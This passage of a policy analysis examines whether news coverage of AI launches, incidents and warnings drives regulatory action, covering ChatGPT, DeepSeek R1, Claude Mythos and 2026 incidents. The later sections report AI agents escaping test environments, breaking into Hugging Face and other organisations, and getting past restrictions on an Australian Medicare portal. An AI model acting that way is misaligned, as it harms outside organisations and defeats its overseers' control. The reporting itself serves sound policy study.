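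Interest and support can move in opposite directions. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories, a standard tool of advocates, could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A better experiment would record legislators' positions on actual bills, and Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, described one to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. He briefed about 75 members of a southern state legislature on four bills each, drawn at random from 16, to see whether the information changed their positions.

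Schiff and Schiff also found that offices engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI and in legislatures with more staff and resources. News coverage may likewise have the most influence while a subject is new, provided that someone has time to follow it up.

Much else happens before that interest becomes law. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and examined debates over AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They attribute the parties' early cooperation partly to advocates who brought in academics both sides trusted, proposed flexible rules, and tied AI to policy areas the parties were not already fighting over. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists coordinated better and legislators turned to tougher rules.

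Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted for the study answered its survey, and its case studies cover only laws that passed, so they can't explain why other bills failed. The study did not set out to measure the influence of news, but it suggests why heavy coverage might lead to a weak law or none, since coverage can put AI on the agenda without determining who writes the bill.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

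Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and to 504 a year later. The two rounds happened to fall before and after the surge in AI coverage that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
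|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The industry's most famous launch came before a large rise in officials' support for regulation. That fits the rival claim about the quantity of coverage, but it doesn't test the critics' claim about tone.

Other things besides coverage also changed between the surveys. By the second one, many officials could have tried ChatGPT themselves, and several AI researchers and executives had publicly warned about the technology. Altman appealed to the Senate for licensing in May 2023, around the time the second survey began. Different officials answered each year, so the survey can't show that any of them changed their mind.

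Officials' support for specific policies, such as rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe and fair, did not change significantly. Hatz and colleagues describe these views as stable, but the survey could easily have missed a shift of much less than ten percentage points, because each official saw only five of the 15 policy questions, leaving roughly 170 answers per policy each year. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative did rise, from 35 to 55 percent.

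Most of these officials will never regulate a frontier model. More than half thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel informed enough to make them. Their answers are better evidence of how the political class saw AI than of what governments were about to do.

Bill counts are a more direct measure of official action. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but only 14 became law that year. State laws from 2023 covered subjects such as police use of AI, privacy, and faked images in political advertising.

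### How big news elsewhere reduced disaster relief

The best evidence that news coverage changes what a government does, not only what officials say, comes from American aid to foreign disaster victims. Eisensee and Strömberg begin with two storms in India. The first killed 250 people when there was little other news. American television networks reported it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid. The second killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a teenager shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no American aid.

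Two storms could differ by chance, so Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern across thousands of disasters. They measured how crowded the news was by the minutes evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories. When those stories took up 2.4 more minutes on average over the 40 days after a disaster, the networks were about 4 percentage points less likely to cover the disaster, and the government was about 3 points less likely to send relief. These effects are large because the networks covered only about 10 percent of the disasters, and only about 20 percent received relief.

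If crowded news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air, then a 4-point drop in coverage caused a 3-point drop in relief, which implies that being on the news raises a disaster's chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The full calculation gives 68 points, with a very wide margin of error. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, meaning those that make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. Coverage matters less for a catastrophic earthquake, which gets aid regardless, or a small landslide, which rarely gets any. Across all disasters, the average effect of coverage is probably no more than 16 points.

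The calculation would be invalid if big news distracted officials directly. Eisensee and Strömberg tested for this by excluding the Olympic Games that had caused political disputes and, separately, the busiest third of news periods in each year. The pattern held both times.

In AI, the equivalent of a borderline disaster would be a serious but unspectacular finding, such as a testing institute's report that a new model is harder to monitor than the last one. The report might make the evening news and reach a minister on a quiet day, but reporters might never read it if it came out on the day of a popular launch. Other news may crowd out gradual problems especially easily. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied disaster reporting by 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that it favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods and droughts.

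However, the Olympics have nothing to do with storms in India, whereas an AI launch gives reporters a reason to write about AI. Fried's launch-day Axios article on GPT-6 Astra covered the model's monitoring problems, which might otherwise have received little attention. A launch can therefore crowd out some safety stories and create others, and we can't tell from the disaster study which effect is larger. News websites have unlimited space, so crowding out is probably weaker there than it was in half-hour television bulletins, but reporters' time and readers' patience are still limited.

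The decision to send relief was also unusually easy to make. In those years, an ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 without asking Congress, and relief officials then decided whether to send more. A law on AI needs months of negotiation and a majority of votes, so one week crowded with other news is unlikely to decide the outcome. Crowding out seems more likely to affect quick decisions that one official can make alone, such as whether to send a company a list of questions.

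### Publicity and faster drug approval

News attention does not always make a regulator stricter. A 2002 study by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tended to approve new drugs sooner when they treated diseases with more news coverage. In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), he said that "better organized and more newsworthy patients tend to get quicker results". Asthma killed more Americans than arthritis, but the FDA took longer to approve asthma medicines. Carpenter attributed this to arthritis patients being older, richer and more politically active.

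His explanation starts with the agency's reputation. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, a later recall can't undo the damage and may make it worse, so the agency benefits from waiting for more evidence. But waiting leaves patients without the drug, and the agency feels more pressure to act when those patients are organised and in the news. Publicity about a disease makes delay more embarrassing without changing the risk from the drug.

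Coverage may only be a sign of other pressures. The drugs approved faster included those for diseases that kept people in hospital longer, which the FDA had good medical reasons to hurry. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) measured coverage of each disease in the Washington Post and on broadcast news when a company submitted its drug, which makes it very unlikely that the approval caused the coverage. But they accept that coverage both reflects how well patients have organised and adds to their influence, so they can't separate the effect of the press from that of the patients.

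AIDS patients used both organisation and publicity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, the FDA announced new procedures in 1988 under intense pressure from gay activists. The procedures let companies with promising drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening illnesses skip the final phase of testing in some cases. That may well have been the right decision for people who were dying.

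Rushing regulators can also do harm. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that these drugs are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. The Harvard Gazette later quoted Carpenter as suggesting that drug safety might improve if deadlines had less influence on the FDA. This evidence concerns deadlines rather than news coverage, so it doesn't show that publicity has rushed regulators into harmful decisions.

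Reports that AI will soon cure diseases could put similar pressure on an AI regulator. The regulator might check each model less thoroughly even while it held meetings, hired staff and published decisions, all of which would count as regulatory attention. This could happen only if the regulator had the power to delay a release. The American review of Astra was voluntary and involved no approval that news coverage could speed up.

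Carpenter's findings give less support to the idea that hype about a product speeds its approval. He measured coverage of diseases, not of drug companies or their founders. He also pointed out that if market size had determined approval speed, the FDA would have approved Viagra and other expected best-sellers many times faster than a drug for a rare leukaemia, which it did not. The closest parallel in AI would be sympathetic reporting on people waiting for a treatment, which could put more pressure on a regulator than a flattering profile of a chief executive.

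### Why legislators need publicity more than agencies do

Legislators can work on hundreds of subjects, and few legislators have any duty to choose AI. Publicity gives them a reason to choose it, because voters may notice and reward them. Schiff cites the political scientist William Gormley, who used "board room politics" to describe complex issues that the public ignores and that officials and industry settle among themselves. If celebratory coverage keeps independent testing out of public discussion, the effect should be greatest in legislatures, where testing may never come up unless an outsider raises it.

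An agency has less freedom to ignore a subject than a legislator does. Its founding law sets its duties, and applications, complaints and incident reports arrive whether or not the press has covered them, as the former employee's letter about Theranos did. News coverage can't give an agency powers that the legislature has withheld, but it can affect which cases officials take up first and prompt other people to complain.

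Agencies also form opinions of companies from their own dealings with them. Carpenter and colleagues examined why large drug companies got faster approvals, using data on 766 drugs. They found no consistent sign that political influence was responsible. Between 30 and 55 percent of the advantage came from the FDA's familiarity with companies that had submitted many drugs before, and familiarity could help even a company whose safety record was slightly below average. An AI regulator would deal repeatedly with the same few developers, and its staff could come to trust them even without favorable news coverage.

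Legislators and regulators also depend on each other. A legislature decides what an agency may inspect, and that decision can last for years. Celebratory coverage while legislators are drafting an AI law could therefore matter more than the same coverage after the law passes. Legislators also set the agency's budget every year, so if the public loses interest, the agency may have too few inspectors to handle the complaints it receives.

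## What did regulators do after widely covered AI launches?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would share with only a few organisations. All three launches received wide news coverage, and officials in several countries acted within six months of each one. They mostly used existing powers over personal data, government devices and bank security. Very few of their actions gave anyone outside the companies a way to test a frontier model for safety.

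### ChatGPT

Early articles about ChatGPT were full of wonder. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, in a column reprinted by the NZ Herald, found it smarter, weirder and more flexible than other chatbots. Business reporters asked how it would affect Google. In *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, written for Fortune, Mollman (2022) asked both services about Bakugan, a toy his son wanted, and preferred ChatGPT's one clear paragraph to Google's adverts and links.

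Reporters also named many risks. Roose mentioned cheating at school, mass unemployment and users who had already got around the chatbot's safety rules. Metz (2022), in *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?*, focused on falsehoods that chatbots make up or that people could use them to spread. The BBC's *ChatGPT* quoted Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who raised disinformation, copyright and privacy. Lopez (2022), in *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star*, raised human extinction in the New York Times morning newsletter, citing a survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

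None of these five writers asked whether someone outside OpenAI should have tested ChatGPT before its release. Roose assumed that OpenAI had released it partly so the public would find its weaknesses, and he expected later versions to fix them. In Entman's terms, the articles described several problems, but the only remedy in them was OpenAI's next product.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, comparing the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract calls the rise tenfold. Software labelled the sentences that mentioned AI, and the share of articles with at least one sentence labelled as being about danger, deception, crime or something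 similar rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

By those figures, articles that mentioned danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377, while other articles rose from about 82 to about 465. The total number of articles grew much more than the share that mentioned danger, which is consistent with the rival claim that heavy coverage of a launch brings worry with it.

The share of danger-related sentences in which AI itself was the threat also rose, from about a third to about two thirds, based on 200 sentences from each period coded by two people. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other misuse, and from vague references to "AI risks". However, the second period runs to the end of May 2023 and includes that spring's open letters about AI, so Ryazanov and colleagues can't separate the effect of the launch from that of the letters.

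Italy was the first country to block ChatGPT over OpenAI's handling of personal data. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by cutting off access there.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the final decision in the case, traces the authority's investigation to press reports of a ChatGPT fault on 20 March. The fault had shown some users the titles of other people's chats, and OpenAI later confirmed that it could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) mentions months of heavy coverage of ChatGPT as well as the leak.

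The Garante then found problems unrelated to the fault. OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people, and nothing stopped young children from using it. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) listed what OpenAI had to do by 30 April for the block to be lifted, including providing a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the main conditions, and the service returned to Italy that day.

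The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a publicity campaign to tell Italians what it did with their data. OpenAI's first attempt included newspaper advertisements and an interview in La Repubblica with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, partly about how people could keep their data out of training. The Garante objected strongly that OpenAI hadn't agreed the campaign with it first, and later judged the company's plans unlikely to reach enough people.

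Authorities in Spain, France and several German states opened inquiries that same spring. Regulatory attention was high by the summer of 2023, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the inquiries into ChatGPT's launch period had produced only one final penalty, Italy's €15 million fine, and that a court in Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The quick order of 2023 achieved more than the fine, since OpenAI changed its product within weeks.

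The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took longer. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) reported the investigation on 13 July, about six weeks after the six-month mark. The agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records, and its main concerns were personal data and damage to people's reputations. News coverage may have encouraged the FTC, but the agency also had more direct reasons to act. JD Supra's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) notes that a campaign group had filed a complaint on 30 March and added to it on 10 July, and that several groups of users had just sued the company.

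A change to the draft EU AI Act came closer to independent oversight. On 11 May 2023, two European Parliament committees voted 84 to 7 for a version with special rules for foundation models, general systems that companies adapt to many uses. Inside Privacy (2023) described these rules as perhaps the biggest change from earlier drafts. The rules suggested that developers involve independent experts in evaluating a model's safety, but gave outside testers no right of access.

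ChatGPT very probably influenced that vote. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release referred to foundation models "like GPT", and Euronews (2023) mentioned ChatGPT when explaining the new duties. But the European Commission had already proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its own version with provisions on general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, which was too soon for news coverage of the chatbot to have produced those provisions.

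Britain did the most for safety testing. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, at first largely to build up the country's own capability. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Before the institute was set up, ministers had also heard about the open letters and Altman's Senate testimony, so it is impossible to tell how much ChatGPT's launch contributed to its creation.

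### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek reported that R1 performed almost as well as the leading closed models and had cost a small fraction as much to train. Machine-learning researchers paid attention immediately. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), the wider public reaction peaked a week later, on 27 January. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost about $590 billion in market value in one day.

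R1 was the same model on both dates, so officials could have started on 20 January if they were responding to its technical properties. But the amount of news and the number of people using the app changed during the week.

Much of the coverage presented R1 as part of a contest between China and the United States. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The interest lasted, and across 2025 CARMA found DeepSeek in 19 percent of AI coverage, second to ChatGPT at 36 percent.

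Warnings about privacy came almost as quickly. A technical paper, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), cites news reports from late January. The BBC covered Australian advice to be careful with DeepSeek, Forbes asked whether readers should delete the app, and Reuters reported on 29 January that the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. The paper also cites the security firm Wiz, which had found an exposed DeepSeek database containing chat histories. These references show that reporters were writing about more than markets and national rivalry, though one paper's references are not a fair sample of the news.

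Italy's Garante ordered a block on DeepSeek on 30 January, ten days after the release and only three days after publicity peaked. DeepSeek had told the authority that European law didn't apply to it, which probably hurt its case. Texas barred the app from state government devices on 31 January, and Australia barred it from federal ones on 4 February. In mid-February, South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads until DeepSeek improved its handling of personal data.

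Many of these governments had already removed TikTok, another Chinese-owned app, from official phones in 2022 and 2023. Such bans are also among the easiest actions a government can take, because they need no new agency or technical investigation and few voters will miss the app.

Officials gave safety testing much less attention. The bans in those weeks were about personal data and foreign influence. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test in which R1 blocked none of 50 harmful requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after the launch. It found them far easier than American models to hijack or to prompt into giving harmful answers.

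That evaluation followed from an administration plan for winning the AI race, which also required the testers to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Rivalry with China seems to have led to this government safety test, but the test targeted a Chinese product, so it posed little threat to an American company with a similar weakness.

The AI summit that opened in Paris on 10 February gave safety less attention than the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he also presented the technology race as a struggle between democratic and authoritarian governments by warning European allies against "partnering with such regimes".

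This change of tone began before the DeepSeek market shock, which came only two weeks before the summit. France had already chosen to call the meeting an "action" summit. Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before most people had heard of it. R1 gave opponents of regulation a vivid example, but they had already won the argument in Washington.

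CARMA found that in the same month the press began to hold AI companies, rather than governments, responsible for where AI was going. It linked this change to the DeepSeek bans, the summit, European investment plans, Musk's fight with OpenAI and a series of crimes involving AI. Because all of these happened in one month, nobody can say what DeepSeek contributed. But if the finding is right, stories about official bans helped to spread the idea that safety was mainly the companies' job.

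### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself made the danger of Mythos the main news. It said the model's abilities could reshape cybersecurity, so it set up Project Glasswing, in which Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other partners would work to secure the world's most important software (Anthropic, 2026).

The model alarmed early commentators, but they approved of the company. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, on the day of the announcement, that restricting the model sounded necessary to him. He reported that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The next day, Carvão (2026) called the project a "consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" in the Forbes article *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*. He attributed the figure of thousands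 to Anthropic, and hardly anyone outside the company and its partners could have checked it that week.

Coverage like this only partly fits the argument about celebratory coverage. Like a flattering launch story, it relied on the company's evidence and made the company look brilliant and responsible. But it also focused on a serious risk, which, according to that argument, flattering stories leave out.

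Financial authorities reacted within days. By Friday 10 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of the biggest American banks. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. People familiar with the Washington meeting told Retail Banker International that Powell's presence pointed to concern about the whole financial system, although the Trump administration had recently been in a dispute with Anthropic.

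Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos back "until our officials have figured everything out". Hassett did not name a test that the model had to pass, and Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. Although this kind of agreement resembles the government approval before release that critics of the voluntary system want, the company can end it whenever it chooses.

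In Britain, officials seem to have grown more worried over time. The Bank of England convened a group on 22 April to discuss Mythos. Its members include the chief executives of the country's eight largest banks, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that the group concluded the industry was "prepared" and also mentioned AI's opportunities for growth.

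Three weeks later, on 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury took a very different tone. They warned jointly that current frontier models were already better at cyber tasks than a skilled human, and worked faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) adds that Anthropic had agreed, at the request of the Bank of England's governor, to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities around the world. The excitement of launch week had passed, so the officials were probably responding to what they had learned since.

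Regulators pointed banks and other financial firms to existing rules on withstanding disruption, according to the law firm Linklaters. Under the EU's rules, financial firms must assess cyber threats, and some must arrange realistic test attacks on their own systems. So Mythos did lead officials to seek stress testing, but of banks' defences rather than the model. Anthropic still decided who could use the model, and it later sorted applicants into three levels of access.

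Officials might have done all this without any news coverage. JPMorganChase was one of Anthropic's launch partners, so at least one of the largest American banks didn't depend on the press for its information, and regulators talk to banks constantly. Events after the first three months are even harder to attribute to the launch, because from July onwards AI companies were disclosing that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

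### Which risks officials took up

| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early coverage | Wonder, and a threat to Google | A contest with China and a market shock | A dangerous ability and a restricted release |
| Risks reporters named | Falsehoods, cheating, job losses; sometimes privacy or extinction | Misuse and leaks of personal data | Attacks on software and banks |
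| First major official act | Italian block, after 120 days | Italian block, after 10 days | US meeting with bank chiefs, within 3 days |
| Other acts within six months | Draft EU rules for foundation models; British taskforce | Bans on government devices; Korean suspension of downloads | British joint warning; agreed briefing for the Financial Stability Board |
| Other explanations | A data leak, huge numbers of users, open letters | The TikTok precedent, a new US government | The model's real abilities, direct contact with the company |

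The space a risk received in early coverage poorly predicted what officials did about it. In the ChatGPT articles, Carly Kind mentioned privacy in part of one sentence, while Lopez devoted several paragraphs to extinction and nearly everyone worried about false answers. Italy acted on privacy because it had an authority that had a law to enforce and could issue an urgent order. No agency had comparable power over a model that might one day escape human control.

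With DeepSeek and Mythos, too, officials acted on the parts of the problem already within their authority. Privacy regulators dealt with data, governments with their own phones, and central banks with banks. This limits what better launch coverage could have achieved. Even if every reporter in December 2022 had demanded independent safety tests of ChatGPT, few officials anywhere could have ordered one. Most places would have needed a new law first, and the EU was one of the few where legislators were already writing a suitable one.

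The delay between launch and response shrank from 120 days to 10 and then to 3, which may reflect growing sensitivity to news about AI, but the responses aren't equivalent. A treasury secretary can arrange a meeting in an afternoon, whereas blocking a service requires legal grounds. The Garante had also worked out its legal position on chatbots in 2023 and could use it again in 2025.

### The frame or the product?

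News coverage of DeepSeek strongly framed AI as a race between countries, and the official response was strict. But that framing may have had little to do with Italy's decision to block DeepSeek. European privacy regulators have also been tough on American companies without a celebrated launch or any talk of a national contest. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the Irish regulator got Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024. Two months later, the regulator went to court to stop X from using such posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

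The bans on government devices are harder to explain without the rivalry with China. In the Cisco test, Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 100 percent for R1, but it led to no similar rush of bans. If safety had been the reason, both models should have worried governments. But DeepSeek's app sent users' data to China, while organisations can run Llama on their own computers. The location of the data is a real property of the product, although it alarms American and Australian officials largely because they see China as a rival. The response to one Chinese launch isn't enough to separate the effect of data concerns from that of the rivalry.

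The problem is worse for Mythos, because Anthropic supplied both the dangerous model and the account of how dangerous it was. The British statement of 15 May is a small clue, because it referred to current frontier models in general, which suggests that Mythos wasn't the only one with worrying abilities by then. If rival models were nearly as good at hacking and their releases didn't bring bankers to Washington, the way Anthropic announced Mythos must have made some difference. To find out, researchers would need to compare each model's score on the same hacking tests with the official response to it.

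Researchers would also need to study some less famous launches. These three were chosen because they caused a stir, so they make it seem that launches generally do. Roose remembers a flurry of excitement over GPT-3 in 2020, but no privacy authority blocked it, although OpenAI had trained it on text from the internet in much the same way. Far fewer people could use GPT-3, which suggests that officials respond partly to the number of users. That number tends to rise with the amount of news.

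The ChatGPT articles were the most admiring of the three sets, and regulators responded most slowly to that launch, as the critics would expect. But ChatGPT was also the first of the three to launch, and in December 2022 few regulators knew what to do about a chatbot.

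## Do incidents and warnings draw more regulatory attention than launches?

In 2026, incidents drew more regulatory attention than launches. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems, officials began asking developers how they tested and controlled their models, a question they had seldom asked after a launch. Warnings have drawn attention less consistently. Politicians cited two famous ones in 2023, but the heavily covered resignation in September 2026 doesn't seem to have led to any official action by itself.

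### Two letters and a summit

In an open letter on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked for independent experts to audit the safety rules the laboratories would write during the pause. No major laboratory paused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Amodei and hundreds of researchers signed it.

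Officials cited both the pause letter and the extinction statement. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament, most of them working on the AI Act, wrote that the pause letter was alarmist in places but right that AI needed political attention, and they called for a world summit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September. *Big bang, low bar* calls it surprising that the subject was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

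The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm, and several developers agreed that governments could test new models before release. That came much closer to independent oversight than the blocks and fines that followed ChatGPT's launch.

The letters can't account for all of the regulatory attention, because the EU and Britain both had work on foundation models under way when the extinction statement appeared. If the letters influenced governments, they probably did so directly rather than through voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both letters and the summit.

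### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, also during tests.

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes officials saying on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents privately before going public, so the European Commission did not need news coverage to learn of them. Another official said the incidents showed how important it was for developers to monitor their models.

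Two days later, on a date legislators had set in 2024, the Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models. By 1 September it had sent requests to more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) links the requests to the break-ins. The Commission's spokesman was more reserved when asked about the incidents, saying that the Commission was in close contact with both companies and took the matter very seriously.

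Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies got questions about safety and about 20 got questions about copyright. Copyright has nothing to do with break-ins, so the Commission would probably have sent a first round of questions that autumn even without the July incidents. But Virkkunen did cite the incidents as evidence that some developers could not control their own services.

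The second round of questions is harder to attribute to the calendar. On 6 November the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press.

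Her remark is unusually direct evidence that news coverage contributed to regulatory attention. The reporters helped by supplying facts the regulator did not have, regardless of whether their articles admired or attacked the companies.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Its legal case may be weak, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt the law covers these incidents, but a Commission official thinks it can apply when a model escapes from its test environment and affects the European market. People familiar with the plans told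 Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines got past the restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

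Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York two weeks later. The response included a forensic investigation and a taskforce to decide whether the government's procedures could cope with AI incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese complained personally to Altman and raised the breach in his speech to the United Nations.

Australians learned about the breach from their prime minister, so news coverage of it can't have prompted the taskforce. July's coverage of Hugging Face may still have had an influence by showing politicians that voters would care about such incidents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

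Officials seem to have responded to the novelty of an AI agent breaking in while doing routine research, and to OpenAI's long silence. The size of the damage doesn't explain their reaction. OpenAI said its agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". By comparison, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches that exposed the personal data of 9.5 million Optus customers and about 9.7 million Medibank customers.

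Some of the official work had also begun earlier. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute and had created an Office of AI in July to oversee national standards. On 21 September it joined more than 20 countries in a call, started by Finland and Norway, for control of frontier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining. It also quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, as saying that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models. A taskforce on how government departments handle incidents would not provide that oversight.

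### A resignation in launch week

On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives". He also suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

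The timing makes the episode a rough test of whether good news about AI crowds out bad. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra five days earlier. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that on the day of the resignation, OpenAI also announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems in mathematics. Even so, the post containing Coxon's warning drew millions of views within a short time, and television programmes were still interviewing him later in the month.

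But it probably helped that he was not alone. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown and for governments to intervene. The July break-ins also gave reporters concrete incidents to cite alongside the warning.

The official response is much harder to find. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) collected first-day reactions from an investor, a former presidential candidate, a writer and a broadcaster. When officials in Canberra and Brussels explained their actions over the following weeks, they talked about break-ins. In dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen says that warnings of extinction could be part of the marketing, and that a company that thinks its system is very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

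Coxon may still have had some influence. It is awkward for a government to do nothing after two weeks of alarming television, and politicians don't always say what prompted them to act.

### The White House accord

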